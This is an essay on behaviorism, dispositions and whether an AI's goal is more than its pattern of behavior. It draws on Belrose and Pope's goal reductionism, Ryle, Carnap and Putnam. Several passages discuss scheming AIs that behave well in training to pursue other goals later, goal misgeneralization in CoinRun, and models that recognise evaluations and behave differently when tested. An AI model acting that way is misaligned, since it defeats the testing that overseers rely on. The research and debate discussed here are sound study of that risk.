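# Behaviorism, Dispositions and AI Goals: Is a Goal More Than a Pattern of Behavior?

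## What it means to say that an AI has a goal

A goal is an outcome that someone or something aims at. People ascribe goals to one another and now also to artificial intelligence (AI) systems. They say, for instance, that a chess program aims at checkmate or that a coding assistant aims at software that runs. Philosophers disagree about what makes such a statement true. Some think it describes only how the system tends to behave, while others think it describes something inside the system that makes it behave that way. Behaviorists raised this question about human beings in the first half of the twentieth century, and it now matters for AI safety. Researchers in that field worry that a system might behave well throughout testing while having a goal that its developers would reject, and whether that can happen depends partly on what a goal is.

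Suppose two chatbots, A and B, gave word-for-word identical answers to the same ten thousand questions. An engineer says that A wants to help its users and that B wants their approval. Since their answers were identical, she must explain the difference in some other way. She could say that the two would answer differently on some question that nobody asked. For example, a user who has put his savings into a failing restaurant might ask whether his plan is sound, hoping to hear that it is. The truth would help him but lose the chatbot his approval. Or she could say that something inside B tracks how pleased the user will be, and that nothing inside A does. If she can say neither, a colleague may fairly suspect that she is describing the same thing in two ways.

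B is plausible. Chatbots often answer differently when a user rephrases a question, and Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, suggest that one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce the varied replies. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behavior becomes a weaker sign of good goals as systems grow more capable, because helpful behavior can serve other goals too.

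### Weights, training and policy

Both chatbots are neural networks, which are mathematical functions that take in numbers and return numbers. Each layer of a network multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed rule to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes large language models, the kind of network behind chatbots, as functions with billions of weights and some extra machinery for turning the output into text. Given "The cat sat on the", the function returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The extra machinery picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

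Training sets the weights. In its main phase, as Goldstein and Levinstein explain it, a program feeds the network the opening of an existing text and compares the network's probabilities with the real continuation. After "every unhappy family is unhappy in its own", the real next word is "way", so the program adjusts the weights slightly to make "way" more probable. A later phase, fine-tuning, turns the text predictor into a conversational assistant. People or other AI systems rate its replies, and the program adjusts the weights to make highly rated kinds of reply more likely. A and B become hard to tell apart in this phase because the ratings record the raters' approval. As long as raters approve of exactly those replies that help, training rewards both helping and pleasing.

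Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and determine how the network responds to any input. This rule is the network's policy. A policy π assigns a probability π(*a* | *s*) to each action *a* in each situation *s*. For a chatbot, *s* is all the text so far and *a* is the next token.

Tests can cover only a tiny part of this rule. If a chatbot's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible prompts of just twenty tokens, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try.

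A system's behavior on a small sample of inputs can carry over to the rest. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) discusses a network that learned addition from 992 of 100 million possible sums and could still handle sums outside that set. Anyone could check that network on all 100 million sums, but nobody can test a chatbot on every possible input. The tests that people do run are not a random sample of its inputs, because testers choose situations that they have thought of and can set up safely. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can also tell an evaluation from ordinary use and change their behavior to suit. Such a model may behave differently in untested situations in just the respect that matters.

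### Salt that never meets water

Claims about what something would do in conditions it has never met are ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example that salt dissolves in water, which is true even while no salt is dissolving. A pinch of salt sealed in a jar is soluble even if it never touches water. Solubility is a disposition, a tendency to do something under certain conditions, which a thing can have without ever meeting those conditions. Contact with water is its manifestation condition, the circumstance in which the disposition would show itself. What the salt would have done in water is counterfactual behavior, meaning what a thing would do in situations that have not arisen.

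If a jar of powdered quartz sat next to the salt for a thousand years, neither powder would do anything, yet the salt would be soluble and the quartz would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) calls this a mysterious way for objects to differ, since the difference lies only in what they might have done. A and B may differ in the same way.

In the 1920s and 1930s, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define words like "soluble" by observable events alone. Under his rule, if someone puts *x* into water, then *x* is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule doesn't determine whether salt is soluble if nobody has put it into water. Carnap accepted that gap, though many of his colleagues did not. A developer who ascribes goals to an AI purely on the basis of its past answers has to accept a similar gap, because those answers don't establish how the AI would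 respond to prompts that nobody has tried.

Later philosophers defined dispositions using "would": a thing has the disposition to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C obtained. This definition covers the salt in the jar, but it can fail when bringing about the condition changes the thing. In a 1994 example from C. B. Martin, a live electrical wire is attached to a device that detects when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the wire dead just before contact. The wire has the disposition to conduct, but it would not conduct if touched. Testing a model that can recognize tests can also give a misleading result, but the mechanism is different. The model's weights stay the same during the test. Signs of a test are part of the input, and the same policy gives different responses to inputs with and without them. The "would" definition therefore still works for the model,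 provided the conditions are described in enough detail.

### Observed behavior, whole policy, inner cause

Much confusion about AI goals comes from running together three things. Observed behavior is what the system has done so far, a finite record. The whole policy covers everything that it would do in every situation it could face, most of which will never arise. The inner cause is whatever in the system produces the behavior: in a neural network, the weights and the activity to which they give rise when an input comes in. (Writers on dispositions make a similar cut. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, separates a glass's fragility from its shattering, and both of these from the properties of the glass that cause the shattering, which she calls the causal basis.)

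The weights determine the policy. The policy then determines the record, together with the situations that come up and, where the policy gives only probabilities, chance. But countless policies fit any one record, and different weights can yield the same policy. For example, swapping two units in the same layer of a standard network, along with all their connections, doesn't change the function the network computes. That difference in weights is trivial, but two systems might also reach the same answers by quite different methods, and it is less obvious whether that difference matters.

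The *Belief* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Rudolfo, an alien who arrives by spacecraft and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and a Democratic Party activist. His dispositions to behave are perfectly normal by human standards, but nobody knows what goes on in his head. Many people will say, without needing to know, that he believes a field goal is worth three points. For them, the inner cause matters only because something inside him has to sustain the pattern of behavior. Someone who wants to examine his head before answering thinks that belief depends on what is inside it.

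### Five answers

Philosophers worked out their positions mostly for belief and desire, but the positions carry over to goals.

- Logical behaviorism is the view that one can translate statements about minds into statements about behavior and dispositions to behave; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Behaviorism* names Carnap as its representative and treats Gilbert Ryle as a close relative.
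- Dispositionalism is the view that to have a belief or desire is to have a suitable set of dispositions, possibly including dispositions to think or feel, and its defenders include Ruth Barcan Marcus, Robert Stalnaker and Eric Schwitzgebel.
- Instrumentalism is the view that ascribing goals is a tool of prediction and need not describe anything further in the system, much as W. V. Quine held about ascribing beliefs.
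- Moderate realism about patterns is the view, which Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, defended, that beliefs and goals are as real as the regularities in behavior that they pick out.
- Realism about inner states is the view that a goal is a state inside the system which represents an outcome and causes behavior, and Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske are its best-known advocates.

The line between instrumentalism and realism is not sharp. Stich reports in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism* that Daniel Dennett called his own view "instrumentalism" for years but came to think the label was a tactical error. He had always been a kind of realist, though not Fodor's kind. Fodor's realism, as Dennett (1988) summarized it in a review, holds that beliefs and desires are real states with definite contents that help cause what people do. *Mild realism, causation, and folk psychology* (1995) disputes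 that everyday talk about minds implies this strong realism, and finds insufficient reason to accept that realism.

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, proposes a position between the two. Dennett had defined an intentional system as anything whose behavior one can usefully predict by treating it as a rational agent. List instead takes the explanatory success of this treatment as evidence that the system really is an agent, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but is not the ability itself. Evidence can mislead, so List's view, unlike Dennett's definition, allows the test to be wrong about whether a system is an agent.

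The choice between these views matters most for the two chatbots if their policies are the same throughout. A logical behaviorist will then say that the engineer's distinction is empty. Fodor could accept the distinction if the states that cause the replies represent different outcomes. A dispositionalist's verdict depends on which dispositions count. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025) quotes Stalnaker's account, on which someone who desires an outcome is disposed to act in ways that would probably bring it about if their beliefs are true. By that standard, chatbots with identical policies can hardly differ in their goals unless their beliefs differ too. But a dispositionalist who also counts dispositions to draw conclusions, or to attend to one thing over another, can compare the chatbots on more than their outward replies.

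But if the policies differ somewhere, even the strictest behaviorist can say that A and B have different goals. No position on the list identifies a goal with observed behavior. Ryle did not, and neither do Belrose and Pope, whose "goal reductionism" holds that talk of an AI's goals only sorts patterns of behavior. So it is a mistake to argue that because a system has passed every test, and a goal is nothing more than behavior, the system's goal must be good. The tests cover only observed behavior, but "behavior" in the claim about goals has to mean the whole policy, including what the system would do in situations that were not tested.

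### Goals without minds

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, offers a way to say that chatbots have goals without assuming that they have minds, which many people deny. Philosophers call belief and desire propositional attitudes because they are attitudes toward a proposition, such as believing that it is raining or wanting it to stop. People usually take these to be mental states, so saying that a chatbot has desires seems to imply that it has a mind. The words "goal" and "model" carry less of this implication. In Chalmers's example, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, and one can say this without crediting it with an inner life. He calls such states generalized propositional attitudes and stipulates that they require no mind.

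Chalmers argues that goals in this stipulated sense help to explain and predict what a system does, though a skeptic may object that they are hardly worth discussing if even thermostats have them. It matters a great deal whether an AI system represents a war as something that has happened or as something to bring about, even if the system is not conscious. He grants that someone still has to define the exact conditions for having such a state.

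Chalmers also borrows an old distinction between standing and active attitudes. A sleeping person believes that Paris is the capital of France, though the belief is inactive at the time. He suggests that a network's weights would encode its standing attitudes, and its momentary activity would encode its active ones. A system could then have a standing goal that didn't show in its current activity or its replies. An inner-state realist will say that the weights contain the goal. A dispositionalist will reply that they are only what disposes the system to act in certain ways, as the structure of a salt crystal makes it soluble.

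"Goal" can therefore mean whatever people ascribe to a system when they say that it aims at an outcome, without assuming anything about minds or inner representations. This usage leaves open whether the engineer is right about A and B. If she means that B contains a wish for approval that would not affect its behavior under any conditions, a dispositionalist can tell her that there is no such wish to fear. If she means that B would have lied to the man with the restaurant, the dispositionalist has to agree that this would be a real difference, and ten thousand matching answers have not ruled it out. If goals are dispositions, does the worry about hidden goals go away, or does it become a worry about behavior that nobody has observed?

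## A 2024 argument that AI goals are only patterns of behavior

In February 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope published *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. The paper disputes an argument that training will probably produce a schemer, an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power and pursue some other goal later. According to that argument, this is likely because far more goals would lead an AI to scheme than to behave well sincerely.

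Their main reply was that "more numerous" does not imply "more likely". If it did, neural networks should memorize their training examples and fail on everything else, but mostly they don't. Inferring likelihood from number relies on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility an equal probability when there is no reason to favor any. The philosopher Michael Huemer has suggested applying this principle only to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. A defender of the counting argument could then say that an AI's goal explains its behavior, so it is legitimate to count goals but not behaviors.

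Belrose and Pope wrote a section called "Against goal realism" to rule out that defense. Belrose later described it as an argument in the alternative, meaning a backup in case their main argument fails. Their main argument is that the indifference principle is false, and if it is, the counting argument fails whatever goals turn out to be.

Belrose and Pope define goal realism as the view that goals are explanatorily fundamental, so that an AI's goal explains its behavior. They instead defend goal reductionism, the view that talk of goals is a way of categorizing patterns of behavior. On this view, training gives an AI many rules of thumb that different contexts trigger, and people may or may not find it convenient to sum these up as a goal. Some positions fall between the two, such as that of Dennett, whom Belrose and Pope count as an ally but who took the patterns themselves to be real.

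### A slot for the goal

*Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, describes a picture he finds in some discussions of scheming, in which an AI has a "goal-achieving engine" and a separate "goal slot". If the goal in the slot changed from "cure malaria" to "make paperclips", the engine would work just as well for the new goal.

Belrose and Pope doubt that training would produce an engine that could serve any goal. Training a whole network for one task generally works better than assembling it from reusable parts. They quote Beren Millidge's explanation that such an engine would have to store information that is useless for its present goal and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal.

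John Wentworth, who works on AI alignment, objected in the comments that evolution also shaped organisms as wholes, yet they ended up very modular. How wasteful flexibility is also depends on the task. Information about other goals is useless in a network that plays one game, but a chatbot's users give it a new task with every prompt, so training rewards much of the flexibility that Millidge counts as waste. A goal can also exist inside a system without sitting in a slot. Carlsmith distinguishes "clean" goal-directedness, which fits the slot picture, from a "messy" kind that arises from a tangle of processes. Millidge's point counts only against the clean kind, and whether real networks contain a separable goal is a question for researchers who study their internals.

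### The hospital planner

Belrose and Pope argue that even if a network contains an inner objective, that objective need not match the goal that best describes what the system does. They imagine a hospital system for planning operations. A language model writes N possible plans, a classifier trained on past plans estimates the odds that each will end in a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Anyone who inspected the system would find a search and something that looks like a goal of minimizing lawsuits. Yet when N is small, its choices will look like ordinary plans, because the language model only writes ordinary plans.

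A little arithmetic shows how the two parts share control. Say the language model writes plan *x* with a small probability p(*x*), and let q(*x*) be the chance that a random plan gets a worse score than *x*. If the N plans are independent, the system picks *x* with a probability of about

N · p(*x*) · q(*x*)^(N−1).

With N = 10, a plan that beats 90% of the others comes out about 3.9 times as often as the language model alone would produce it, and a plan that beats half of them comes out about one-fiftieth as often. A plan that the language model never writes has p(*x*) = 0, so it never comes out, however well it would have scored. Belrose and Pope therefore compare the classifier to evidence that shifts the language model's starting probabilities.

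As N grows, the choice of plan depends more on the score and less on the language model's habits. Belrose and Pope expect a system with an enormous N to find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. They don't expect it to avoid lawsuits ruthlessly, for example by blackmailing the hospital's administrator into canceling all surgery. The classifier has learned which features distinguish safe plans from risky ones in the hospital's records. Those features may include mentions of cleaning and checking, but they don't include blackmail, so a blackmail plan would have no special advantage.

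So finding something inside a system that deserves the label "objective" isn't enough to predict what the system will do. Wentworth roughly accepted this, though he expected evolution and training to bring inner goals more or less into line with real things in the world. But the example also shows why it matters how a system works inside. A hospital that ran the planner with N = 10 would see years of sensible, slightly cautious plans. If it then bought faster computers and set N to a billion, it would get an empty operating room, which it could not have foreseen from those plans but an engineer who knew how the planner worked could have guessed.

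Carlsmith objected, in a comment on the essay, that when he buys a flight to New York, he does it because he wants to go to New York, and he has in mind both the goal and how the flight serves it. He thought that goal reductionism might fail to capture that "because". He agreed that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only in some thin sense, but a system that reasons about its goals as strategic people do would have them in a thicker sense. The planner is no evidence about such systems, because it scores the text of plans and has no model of what would happen if someone carried them out.

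### The frog and the fly

Jerry Fodor, the realist about inner states, argued that natural selection could not have produced frogs that aim at flies in particular, because a frog that aims at small black dots catches just as many flies where nearly all such dots are flies. He concluded that something was wrong with the theory of natural selection. Belrose and Pope, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, instead fault his idea of a goal. They argue that there is no precise inner aim for selection to produce. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave suitably in the situations they are likely to encounter, and training only has to do the same for an AI.

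A lot depends on the phrase "likely to encounter". In a laboratory where black pellets drift past, a frog that responds to dots would behave differently from one that responds to something more specific. Humans have already been through a change of surroundings this large. One commenter on the essay pointed to South Korea, where fertility has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. People there descend from a long line of ancestors whose desires led them to have children, but in modern conditions similar desires often don't.

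The claim most relevant to hidden goals is in a footnote, where Belrose and Pope write that goals supervene on behavior, meaning that an agent's goal cannot change without some change in its behavior "in some possible scenario". They add that a change in goals that made no difference in any scenario would have no practical consequences. Wentworth replied that a reductionist could just as well reduce goals to mechanisms inside the system. He called the footnote a decent argument but did not accept it. One reason not to accept it is that goals could supervene on behavior without consisting of behavior. A room's temperature cannot change without changing what a perfect thermometer would read, but temperature does not consist of thermometer readings.

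The remark about practical consequences is much harder to reject. But "some possible scenario" includes every situation that never came up in training or testing, such as the restaurant owner's question, which nobody asked chatbots A and B.

Wentworth also complained that the essay ended up defending behaviorism about language models, and that psychologists had good reasons for abandoning behaviorism. Belrose answered that their reasons had been rather bad, and that the case for behaviorism is much stronger for AI, because training algorithms directly raise the probability of some actions and lower the probability of others. But they do this directly only in the situations that occur during training. In other situations, the probabilities depend on what the new weights happen to do. The essay acknowledges this when it lists, among "major open questions", which patterns of behavior gain or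 lose influence in unfamiliar situations. In a separate debate about whether to pause AI development, Belrose said that developers can clearly steer an AI's behavior in its training environment, and that the question is whether the behavior generalizes. She thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

### The agent that ran past the coin

An experiment from before the essay shows how much that question can matter. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network's weights to make rewarded actions more likely. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. The agent practiced on 100,000 levels, and the coin was always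 at the far right, next to a wall.

Then the researchers moved the coin to random places. The agent still handled the obstacles well, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to use them for a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin agent as its example.

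Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with the coin in random positions. The agent picked up the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved right and sometimes jumped picked it up in 55.50%, because the coin was often in its path. In one level, the trained agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. The team's algorithm, a commercial product, used unrewarded images from the new levels to generate two candidate goals. After a person chose between them and the agent trained a little more, it picked up the coin in 71.70% of levels.

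A goal reductionist can easily describe all this by saying that the agent's rule was always "go right" and that "get the coin" was a bad summary of it. But both summaries fitted the agent's behavior on the training levels. Even after the coin was moved, the agent might have been heading either right or for the wall. To separate these possibilities, Langosco and colleagues built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

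They also examined the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward and guides training but does not choose the moves. It gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. This fits Belrose and Pope's point about inner objectives rather well, because anyone who inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have been wrong. Nobody could have inferred the goal from the training levels either.

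### What it took to change the agent

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it much more reliably in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them anywhere. A later reviewer of Belrose and Pope's counting essay took the 2% result as support for their argument, because many bizarre policies would also have fitted those few extra levels, yet training produced the sensible one.

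Steven Byrnes replied that extra levels would not weed out bad goals in a network capable of scheming, because collecting coins wherever the developers put them until training was over would be a good way to serve almost any goal. He said that this kind of scheming is far beyond the coin agent, and he was not sure that scheming was a good way to think about current language models either.

A 2% share is not always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents on three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and an easy substitute require different actions. In two of the games, standard training kept producing agents that followed the substitute until such levels made up about 10% of the total. In the third game, 1% was enough to prevent this.

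Their explanation is partly mathematical. Let α be the share of revealing levels, and suppose an agent can lose at most one point on any level. An agent that always follows the substitute loses nothing on the other levels, so on average it loses at most α. If training stops once the score is within ε of the best possible, it may stop at that agent when α is no larger than ε. Abdel Sadek and colleagues got better results by using a program to search for levels where the agent fell far short of the best score, and training on those. Their approach assumes that developers can create revealing levels and reward the right behavior in them.

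An agent's behavior in unfamiliar settings is still partly predictable. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular color and shape in a maze. Some trained on one object and some on two in succession. The researchers then put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They scored every object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached first more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back. Shape tended to matter more than color, and preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second. Brown and Young also built a simple model that predicts such preferences from an agent's training history.

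This is the kind of research that Belrose and Pope hoped for, and it begins to answer the question they left open. It also depended on testing unfamiliar situations, using 276 pairs of objects, which carries little risk when the worst outcome is a wrong turn in a maze.

### Different policies with the same test results

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, puts the remaining worry in general terms. An evaluation regime E is a finite testing procedure, and it can produce only certain histories of inputs and responses. A hypothesis θ describes how the system would behave in every possible history, including those outside E. Let P_θ(D) be the probability of getting test data D if θ is true. Two hypotheses θ and θ′ are behaviorally equivalent under E if

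P_θ(D) = P_θ′(D) for every possible D.

Because both hypotheses give the same probabilities for the test results, no analysis of those results can favor one over the other, however many times the tests are run.

The proof uses the fact that the probability of a test history is the product of the probabilities of the tester's inputs and the system's responses. If two policies give the same responses throughout the tests, each history has the same probability under both, whatever the policies would do elsewhere. For the coin agent, E is the set of levels with the coin on the right, and the hypotheses are "get the coin" and "go right".

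Santos-Grueiro also reports results from a simulated grid on which an agent has to avoid lava. One policy always takes the safe path. Another takes it only when it detects plenty of guardrails, and otherwise takes a shortcut. In the tests, where guardrails were always present, the first policy failed in 0.009% of runs and the second in 0.008%. In simulated use, where guardrails were present only half the time, the first failed in 0.024% of runs and the second in 48.381%.

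Santos-Grueiro stresses policies that respond to signs of a test, and he trained a small language model to show that a real network can learn such a policy. The model gave one label when its instructions announced an evaluation and another when they announced deployment, and it made no mistakes on new prompts. After he reworded the announcements, it gave the right label only 15.9% of the time. He also proves that a system's behavior can differ between testing and use only to the extent that its inputs carry information about whether it is being tested. The coin's position carried such information, although it was not an explicit sign of a test and the agent did not need to recognize a test.

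The hypotheses differ in what the system would do, so a strict behaviorist can accept the theorem without accepting goal realism. But the theorem assumes that there are two policies with the same test results but different behavior elsewhere, and it gives no probability that training will produce the bad one. The same limit applies to a lemma in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), which proves that if two objectives favor the same policies throughout training but diverge elsewhere, training *may* produce a capable agent that pursues the wrong one. Concluding that it probably will, because so many policies fit the tests, would again be counting possibilities, which is what Belrose and Pope originally objected to.

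## Ryle's vain man and Putnam's super-Spartans: can mental terms be translated into behavior?

Wentworth complained that Belrose and Pope had ended up defending behaviorism, which psychologists gave up long ago. Philosophers also gave up their own version, logical behaviorism, for reasons that bear more directly on goals. Logical behaviorists claimed that one could translate any statement about a mind into statements about actual or possible behavior.

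### Toothache and temperature

The claim grew out of verificationism, the theory that a statement means whatever observations would verify it. Carnap and Carl Hempel held this theory in the 1930s. On Hempel's account, to say that a room is 23.4 degrees is to say only that certain tests would give certain results. For example, the mercury in a thermometer would stand at the 23.4 mark, and other instruments would give matching readings.

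Hempel treated toothache in the same way. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, "Paul has a toothache" abbreviates a list of statements: Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, he utters the words "I have a toothache" when someone asks what the matter is, and so on. Other people use these signs to check whether Paul has a toothache. If the meaning of a claim is the way to check it, then "Paul has a toothache" means nothing more than the complete list.

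Carnap gave a similar argument in *Psychology in Physical Language*, a 1932 essay reprinted in English in the collection *Logical Positivism*. He compared two sentences, "This wooden support is very firm" and "Mr. A is now excited". He took the first to mean that the support's structure makes it keep its shape under a light load and bend without breaking under a heavier one. He took the second to mean that Mr. A's body is in a state marked by a fast pulse and rapid breathing, and that he would give vehement and unsatisfactory answers to questions. Many psychologists would object that the excitement is something further, behind the bodily state and the answers. Carnap replied that one could equally well claim that a hidden firmness lies behind the structure of the wood, which no physicist would take seriously.

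Carnap considered the objection that we could just ask Mr. A. He replied that a listener has to understand a report before he can believe it, and can understand it only if he can test it. He also described how children learn to make such reports. A mother sees her tired child settle down and says, "Now you are happy to be in bed." The child learns to produce similar words in similar circumstances, so he has learned a further piece of behavior. The argument is somewhat persuasive when applied to chatbots, which learned to write "I want to help" from texts that people wrote and ratings that people gave.

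Carnap's translation already went beyond what Mr. A had done, since it included the answers he would give to questions nobody had asked him. It also referred to a bodily structure, which Carnap expected science to describe directly one day, as physicists had come to define temperature by the motion of molecules. He later changed his mind about the translation, and wrote in a note to the reprinted essay that scientific psychology does better to treat a term like "excited" as part of a theory, with rules that connect the theory only loosely to observations. Hempel moved in the same direction. When the two men gave up verificationism, they lost their reason for expecting a translation.

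### The university and the solicitor

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) thought that teachers, magistrates and novelists already used mental words perfectly well, and he did not want to reform talk about minds for the benefit of science. He thought philosophers had misunderstood how people used these words. Their mistake, which he traced to Descartes, was to believe that each person lives through two histories, a public one in the body and a private one in the mind. Ryle called this "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine".

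He called it a category mistake, which means treating something as a kind of thing it is not. In his example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the university is. The visitor is looking for another building, but the university is the way everything he has already seen is organized.

Ryle thought people make a similar mistake when they take a word for a disposition to name an episode, something that happens at a particular time. A man can be a cigarette smoker while he is asleep. He can't know a fact for two minutes, stop, and start again after a rest. Some dispositions, like the smoker's, show up in only one kind of action, but most of those that matter in describing people show up in many. A solicitor drafts wills, defends clients and witnesses signatures. Nobody sees him "solicitoring", and anyone who insisted this was a separate activity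 would have to suppose he did it behind locked doors. Ryle believed philosophers had put knowing and believing inside the head by the same reasoning.

By the same reasoning, if chatbot B wants approval, it doesn't have to show this in any one kind of reply. It might flatter the user in one conversation, keep quiet about a mistake in another, and suddenly change its opinion when the user disapproves, so a test for flattery could miss the want.

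### Why the vain man boasts

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle denies that when we explain a man's boast to a stranger by his vanity, we are citing a pang of vanity that made him boast. He compares two ways to explain why a window broke. We can name the event that caused the break, such as a stone hitting the glass, or we can say that the glass was brittle, which names no event. To call the glass brittle is to claim that it would shatter, rather than stretch or dissolve, if something struck it sharply, and this break is an instance of that.

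Vanity corresponds to the brittleness. If he boasted from vanity, then he boasted on meeting the stranger, and his boasting fits the general truth that whenever he sees a chance to win admiration and envy, he does whatever he thinks will win them. This is not a translation into pure behavior, because it uses the word "thinks". Logical behaviorists ran into the same circle whenever they tried to define a desire without mentioning beliefs. The stranger's arrival corresponds to the stone. Similarly, a polite man passes the salt because he is polite, but he passes it now because his neighbor has just asked for it.

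Ryle had several arguments against the inner pang. If vain people regularly had a special feeling of vanity, they would be the first to know that they were vain, but they are usually the last. A student who works at logic all afternoon out of interest doesn't feel an itch of interest before each line, and if he did, the more interested he was, the more the itches would distract him. Above all, nobody could check that a pang had caused someone else's boast, yet people do find out one another's motives and correct themselves when they get them wrong.

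On Ryle's account, learning that someone is vain is like learning a law of nature that covers one person. Ryle compares a law to a season ticket because it entitles its holder to move from one statement of fact to another. Someone who knows that a guest is vain may infer that he will take it badly if the famous speaker forgets his name, even if no famous speaker has ever done so. Calling him vain does not describe a hidden connection between the two facts. But the inference may still be unreliable if whoever judged him vain had watched him only among friends who admired him.

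Ryle's method for settling doubtful cases fits chatbots A and B closely. Suppose a man leaves a well-paid post for a humble government job in wartime, either from patriotism or to escape military service. Asking him which it was may not help, because he may not be frank, even with himself. Ryle would look at what the man says and does on other occasions, to see whether he is timid and dislikes discipline, or whether he cares little about money and would give up anything to win the war. We can also judge the strength of a motive by seeing what happens when it competes with others. A man who is both greedy and fond of gardening will probably give up his orchids when they cost him money, though until then he may look like any other gardener. For the same reason, someone comparing A with B learns little from questions where the helpful answer is also the one that wins approval.

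Many philosophers have rejected Ryle's claim that a motive is not a cause. Donald Davidson argued in 1963 that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a form of causal explanation. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, traces Ryle's view to an assumption that a cause must be an event that occurs just before its effect. One can drop that assumption and keep the rest of Ryle's account. A window may have been brittle for years before a stone hit it, but its brittleness still made a difference to what happened when the stone hit.

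### Whether Ryle was a behaviorist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, readers have usually credited Ryle with proposing philosophical behaviorism as a replacement for Descartes's theory. Ryle predicted that people would stigmatize his book as behaviorist, and added that this would do no harm.

Place thinks it is right to call Ryle a behaviorist, as long as his behaviorism isn't confused with the American kind, a program for laboratory psychology. Place reconstructs Ryle's behaviorism as following from a view about language. On this view, children learn words from examples that they and their teachers can both observe, so ordinary psychological words must first of all describe what people publicly say and do.

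Owens (2014), in *A Defence of Dispositionalism*, disagrees. He thinks the label did great harm, because when behaviorism failed, people assumed Ryle's view had failed with it. He cites Ryle's description of a skater who believes the ice is dangerously thin. The skater warns others and moves warily, but he also shudders, pictures disasters and has certain feelings. The vain man likewise has rosy daydreams about his successes. Other people can't observe a daydream, and Ryle didn't try to reduce daydreams to anything they could observe.

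Owens has the better case on translation. Place may be right about what psychological words are mainly for, but Ryle lists private imaginings among the signs of a belief, so he is not translating belief into outward behavior. An argument could therefore refute the translation program without refuting Ryle's account of motives.

### People who never wince

The best-known argument of this kind is in Hilary Putnam's *Brains and Behaviour*, a paper he presented in December 1961. By then hardly anyone still expected a full translation, and Putnam remarked that nobody had carried one out. But many philosophers held a weaker view, that the meaning of a word like "pain" guarantees at least some connection with behavior. They might say that people in pain normally wince or cry out, and that anyone who denied this would not understand the word.

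Putnam compared pain to a disease. Doctors first identified polio by its symptoms. After researchers found the virus that causes it, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had polio. This would have been a contradiction if "polio" had meant the symptoms, but the word meant the disease normally responsible for them. In the same way, he argued, pain is normally responsible for wincing, and a cause is not made up of its effects.

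Putnam then imagined a community of super-Spartans. The adults feel pain and dislike it as much as anyone, but for ideological reasons they have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of it. They don't scream, sweat or clench their fists. If someone asks, they may admit in a pleasant voice that they are in agony. If this story makes sense, then adults can be in pain without showing any of its natural signs. But the super-Spartans can still report their pain, so a behaviorist could still hold that pain requires a readiness to report it.

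Putnam closes that gap with a second community, the X-worlders, who have been super-Spartans for so long that they now suppress even talk of pain and pretend not to know what the word means. An X-worlder may chat politely about something else while thinking that he will scream if the pain lasts another minute, and that screaming would disgrace his family. Putnam concludes that the bare statement that someone is in pain implies nothing about their behavior, not even what they would normally or probably do. Both stories are about whether pain requires pain behavior. Ned Block addressed the opposite question, whether the right behavior is enough for pain, with a perfect pretender who has all the dispositions of someone in pain but feels nothing.

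### Does some disposition always remain?

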